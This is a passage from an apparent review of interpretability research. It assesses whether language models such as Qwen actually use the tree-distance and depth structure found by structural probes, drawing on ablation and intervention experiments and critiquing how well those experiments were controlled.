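In the route-finding task, the model has to give the shortest route between two nodes of a three-node or seven-node tree, sometimes by way of a third node. The distance probe maps the vectors of the nodes in the answer into a space of up to five dimensions. The depth probe fits a single direction along which depth increases, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe uses a squared length.

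Across three Qwen models of increasing size, all trained for reasoning, the share of correct routes rose from 23 to 71 to 89 per cent, while the distance probe's mean squared error fell from 1.23 to 0.58 to 0.40. The probes also fitted correct answers better than wrong ones.

Part of this pattern may come from the order in which the answer lists the nodes. On a shortest route, two nodes three places apart in the answer are also three links apart in the tree. A probe that recovered only position in the answer would get every distance right on a correct route with one leg, and half of the routes had one leg. It would do worse on wrong answers, where the written order does not follow the tree. It would also generalize to deeper trees, as the distance probe did, while the depth probe generalized poorly. Routes that double back could separate position in the answer from distance in the tree, because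 they place nodes that are close together in the tree far apart in the answer.

To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, Dawes and colleagues removed the five distance dimensions and the depth direction from every vector the 14-billion-parameter model computed at layer 31. For comparison, they removed six random dimensions, the six directions of greatest variation over the model's whole reasoning text, the six directions of greatest variation over the nodes, or the whole vector. Removing the probed dimensions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the main directions of the reasoning text, and almost as much as removing the main directions of the nodes.

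The model therefore depends on something in those six dimensions, but it may not be the hierarchy. The probes were trained within the ten directions of greatest variation over the nodes, so they were bound to select dimensions that carry a lot of information of every kind. Random dimensions of the whole space are a weak control because they carry little information. Six random dimensions from within those ten directions would be a fairer control.

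The evidence was weaker on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depends on, and the probes were fitted to the resulting graph. The best correlations for the reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. It lost 5.5 per cent of its correct answers when the distance dimensions were removed, against 2.7 per cent for random dimensions. Given its accuracy on the 400 problems, that is about 20 answers against 10. When the depth direction was removed as well, the loss was slightly smaller, at 4.4 per cent, so differences of this size may be partly noise. The effect was much larger in a chat model of the same size, 34 per cent against 6, which Dawes and colleagues attribute to a more fragile computation rather than a stronger hierarchy.

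On questions from the HiBench benchmark about the common ancestor of two nodes, the model kept 52 per cent of its correct answers after the probed dimensions were removed, compared with 73 per cent after random dimensions were removed. But removing the probed dimensions also led the model to correct more of its wrong answers, and overall accuracy stayed at 40 per cent.

### Reading a null or a positive result

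When an intervention has no effect, the safest conclusion is that the model does not depend on that part of the vectors at that layer. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, Lu and colleagues found that pushing the vectors along the classifier's direction changed no answers as intended, at any strength. But replacing the vectors of the two names and the lower verb with those from another sentence corrected some wrong answers. This worked best at layer 26, about ten layers after the classifier had worked best. There, the share of wrong answers corrected was 37 percentage points higher when the model had answered the donor sentence correctly than when it had answered it wrongly. From the first test alone, they would have concluded that the model does not use information about who is to leave.

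A positive result supports the claim that the model uses what the probe finds if the model's output changes as the new parse predicts. A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence, since almost any large disturbance will cause one. Tucker and colleagues' experiments on ambiguous sentences meet this standard because the two parses shifted the model's predictions in opposite directions.

However, the changed vectors may be unlike any that a real sentence would produce. In the 2021 experiments, adjustment continued until the probe's error had stopped falling for 5,000 steps. Structural probes make sizeable errors on ordinary sentences, so the changed vectors probably matched the target parse more closely than natural ones do. The later layers might respond to such vectors in ways that play no part in normal processing. Tucker and colleagues suspected this when the strongest changes made the question-answering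 model perform worse again, and Lu and colleagues found that strong interventions made the model favour one answer option regardless of the sentence.

Swapping in vectors from real sentences, as Chen and Chin did with main verbs, reduces this risk but also replaces everything else the vectors contain. A more precise test of a structural probe would take two sentences with the same words but different parses and swap only the part of each vector that the probe's map keeps. Preceding context could determine each parse. If the model uses that part, its predictions should follow the parse of the donor sentence, and swapping an equally large part from other dimensions should leave them unchanged.
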